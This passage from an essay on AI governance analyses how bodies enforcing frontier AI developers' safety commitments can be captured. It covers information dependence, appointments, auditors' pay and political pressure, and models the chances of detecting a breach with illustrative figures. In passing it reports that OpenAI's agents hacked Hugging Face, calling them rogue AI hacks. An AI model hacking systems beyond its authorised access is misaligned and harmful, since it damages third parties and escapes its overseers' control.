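Nobody has measured these chances for an AI adjudicator, so these figures are only illustrative. If each of the three steps succeeds 90% of the time, the panel declares a true breach 73% of the time. If the chance of obtaining the evidence falls to 40% and the other two stay at 90%, that figure drops to 32%. Perfect interpretation and perfectly brave judges would then raise it only to 40%, about as much as improving the chance of obtaining the evidence from 40% to 50%.

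All three steps count equally in the formula. If interpretation succeeded only 40% of the time and the other steps 90%, the result would again be 32%. The calculation therefore supports working on the weakest step, but it does not show which step that is.

### The case for putting information dependence first

The argument for ranking information dependence first is that a panel cannot properly find a breach without evidence. On a panel of five, four honest judges can outvote a dishonest one, but a missing record is missing for all of them, and the panel can rarely treat the developer's silence as a substitute.

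The argument also depends on the developer holding most of the evidence. This is usually true, and after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the company even decided which dates METR's investigators could study. But outsiders can check some promises, such as a promise to publish a document, without access to the company's computers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing. Disputes over this kind of commitment are more likely to be about what the developer promised.

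Employees are another source of evidence. Suppose the panel has a 40% chance of getting the evidence from the developer and an independent 30% chance of getting it from an informant. Its chance of getting it from at least one of them is then 58%, which raises its chance of declaring a true breach from 32% to 47%. But informants need protection, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to California's AI law had narrowed the group of people it protects. Fewer protected employees could mean fewer informants, which would make the panel more dependent on the developer.

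A panel that depends on the developer for information can miss a breach even if all its members are honest. A bribe or job offer works only if a judge responds to it, but a developer can withhold a record without the panel's cooperation. Rules on gifts, shares and future employment would not prevent that.

The last premise seems to me the most important, because it concerns the other channels too. If neither the public nor a reviewer can see the evidence, they can't tell a correct acquittal from one that a judge gave in return for a job. So better access to evidence would also make it easier to catch favouritism, threats and careless reasoning.

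Together these premises make a good case for ranking information dependence first for a panel with no special powers. The case is weaker if the bond agreement already requires the developer to log its tests, deposit copies with a custodian and admit the panel's investigators. Suppose those terms raise the chance of obtaining the evidence to 90%, but a shared outlook cuts the chance of interpreting it correctly to 68%. That is the figure for a panel whose judges each recognise a breach 60% of the time. If the judges are 90% likely to declare a breach they have recognised, the panel declares 55% of true breaches. Guaranteeing the evidence would raise this only to 61%, while guaranteeing a correct interpretation would raise it to 81%. Shared outlook may therefore be the largest danger left after the panel has adopted its best defences, even if information dependence was the largest at the start.

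### Three rivals for first place

Judges are chosen before the panel asks for any evidence, so control of appointments can leave the panel short of evidence as well as bias its vote. A lenient investigator may never request the decisive test record, and a lenient judge may accept a poor excuse for its absence.

Appointments are a serious threat mainly because they can affect every step. Coming earlier does not in itself make a channel more harmful, since the order of the steps does not change the product of their probabilities. If lenient appointees lowered the chance of success at each step from 90% to 70%, the panel would declare only 34% of true breaches, nearly as bad as when the chance of obtaining the evidence falls to 40%. Those appointees would also influence every case they heard. I still rank appointments slightly below information dependence for a public panel, because outsiders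 can see who makes the appointments and a random draw from a balanced pool is a fairly simple defence. Without such a draw, appointments could well be the greater danger.

The best causal evidence is on pay, because the Gujarat experiment tested a reform of how auditors were paid, selected and checked, using randomly chosen plants. The evidence on information dependence consists mostly of theoretical models and cases such as the Boeing 737 MAX. A similar experiment on information dependence is unlikely, because AI companies probably won't let researchers decide at random which safety records to hide, but a channel can be dangerous even if researchers can't test it experimentally.

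Pay and information dependence also overlap. The Gujarat auditors measured pollution, so their incentives corrupted the evidence before the regulator saw it. An AI panel that relied on evaluators paid by developers would have the same weakness. Even if hidden records are the larger threat, the panel's designers have good reason to reform evaluators' pay early, because they can be more confident, given the strength of the experiment, that it will help.

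Shared outlook is the hardest rival channel to dismiss because it can sway every judge at once, so adding judges gives little protection. Many of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought targeted remedies for cultural capture were largely intractable. One suggestion was to make policymakers aware of the influence so they could guard against it. That may achieve little, given that the advisers in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiment badly underestimated their own bias.

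However, a shared outlook matters only where a body has room for judgement, so precise commitments limit the damage it can do. The interviews also give only mixed evidence that it is important in AI. Seven interviewees mentioned status, but none suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry as bank regulators had with banks. There were few AI regulators in early 2024 who could have done so.

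For a standing panel with fixed salaries and no special powers over evidence, I would rank dependence on companies for information first, followed by appointments, shared outlook and future jobs. Political pressure would come next if the panel had secure funding and a clear mandate, but near the top if legislators could cut its budget every year. Threats and bribes would come last, mainly because a company risks exposure when it uses them. This ranking is a judgement, since no such panel exists yet.

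### How the order changes with the type of body

Each kind of adjudicator has a different weakest step:

| Body | Greatest danger | Next greatest | First defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standing panel with a bond** | Control of evidence | Choice of judges | A duty to keep records and grant access |
| **State attorney general** | Political pressure over whether to sue | A law that does not cover the conduct | Public reasons for declining a case |
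| **Auditor paid by the developer** | Pay and the hope of rehiring | Control of evidence | Independent assignment, central pay and repeat tests |
| **Industry-funded body** | Control of its budget and leadership | Shared outlook | A compulsory levy and a public majority on the board |
| **One-off arbitration panel** | Choice of arbitrators | Control of evidence | A random draw from a balanced pool |

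A state attorney general can force a company to produce evidence. On 29 September 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena about the Hugging Face incident (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Less than seven weeks later he sued the company, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

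The lawsuit is evidence that a state official will act against a leading developer, at least after a widely reported incident. The attorney general would have less incentive to sue over a breach that got little coverage, because few voters would notice if the office did nothing. Suppose the office has an 80% chance of obtaining the evidence, a court has a 90% chance of interpreting the commitment correctly, and the attorney general is 50% likely to sue over a true breach. The chance of a breach finding is then 36%, and making the first two steps certain would raise it only to 50%.

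A subpoena also cannot help if the law doesn't cover what the company did. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hack. Before signing SB 53, Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, called the veto a mistake. Influence over a law's wording can therefore protect developers even from an attorney general eager to sue. A narrow law alone does not prove such influence, since legislators and governors can have their own reasons for limiting it.

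An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays is in nearly the opposite position. The auditor may see a lot of evidence but hopes to keep the contract. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends that an independent party assess whether a company is following its framework. It distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and its implementation control the risks well enough. Keeping to the narrower question leaves less room for an outlook shared with the developer to influence the auditor's judgment, but the auditor still has to please the client. Anthropic and G42, a technology company based in the United Arab Emirates, have both committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

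Rules on share ownership deal with only part of this problem. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the lead auditor hold no direct equity in the company, and that everyone else involved disclose any they hold. This is sensible, since many frontier AI experts own such shares. But suppose an audit firm expects $4 million in future profit from a client, and a critical report would halve its chance of being rehired. The report would cost the firm $2 million in expected profit, even if nobody there owned shares in the client. The paid auditor cannot make a breach finding, but a report that wrongly clears a company could keep the case from reaching a body that can.

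The main weakness of an industry-funded body is that its members control its money and can influence who leads it. It may have less trouble understanding the evidence, because its members employ many of the leading experts. But those experts may share the accused developer's view of what counts as adequate, and every member would benefit from a lenient interpretation that it could later use itself. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies have more resources than others to help set standards and may be over-represented on standards bodies. One also thought some companies might be deliberately delaying those bodies' work. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could face this problem if its members had to agree on how to carry out a commitment before anyone could enforce it.

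An arbitration panel formed for a single case has no annual budget for politicians to threaten and disbands after ruling, so the choice of arbitrators matters more than anything that happens to the panel later. A developer that expects several disputes will probably know the candidates better than a former employee who brings one complaint, and in the earlier example that advantage cut the chance of a breach finding from 50% to about 16%. If the arbitrators were drawn at random instead, information dependence would become the larger danger, because a temporary panel has no permanent investigators and no experience of the company's records.

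### When false breach findings become the greater danger

The channels discussed so far mostly help the accused developer, and so does the chain of steps. The developer escapes a breach finding if any one step fails, while a rival that wants a false breach finding has to get past all of them. If three independent officials would each wrongly let a case against an innocent developer proceed 20% of the time, all three would do so in 0.8% of cases.

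This protection disappears when one person or body controls every step. For example, if the European Commission wanted to punish a particular developer under the AI Act, no separate official inside the process would have to agree, so court appeals would be an important safeguard. A state attorney general has much less power to produce a false breach finding because a court must rule against the company.

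Many groups besides the accused company's competitors could press for a false breach finding. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the economic interests of many established groups, including universities, health care, financial services, lawyers and media companies. Some of them are well organised and politically powerful. An attorney general who wanted their support, or the votes of people angry about data centres, could gain from bringing a weak case against an AI company even if it failed in court. A false finding would be more likely if the judge received part of the forfeited bond, or if a panel treated any missing record as proof of guilt.

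The share of accusations that are unfounded also affects which error is the greater danger. Suppose a panel finds 73% of true breaches and wrongly finds a breach against 5% of developers that kept their commitments. If it hears 1,000 accusations and 300 are true, it will make 81 false acquittals and 35 false breach findings. If only 20 are true, it will make about 5 false acquittals and 49 false breach findings. At these error rates, false breach findings outnumber false acquittals when fewer than about 16% of accusations are true. If a false acquittal does twice as much harm as a false breach finding, false breach findings do more total harm only when fewer than about 8% of accusations are true.

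Large rewards for informants, or rivals who file complaints to hurt a competitor, could produce a flood of unfounded accusations. A preliminary review could remove many of them before they reached the judges, but it would also give a developer one more step at which to stop a justified case. If the review let through 90% of true breaches and the other three steps each succeeded 90% of the time, the panel would declare 66% of true breaches, compared with 73% without the review. A second reviewer should therefore re-examine a random sample of the rejected complaints.
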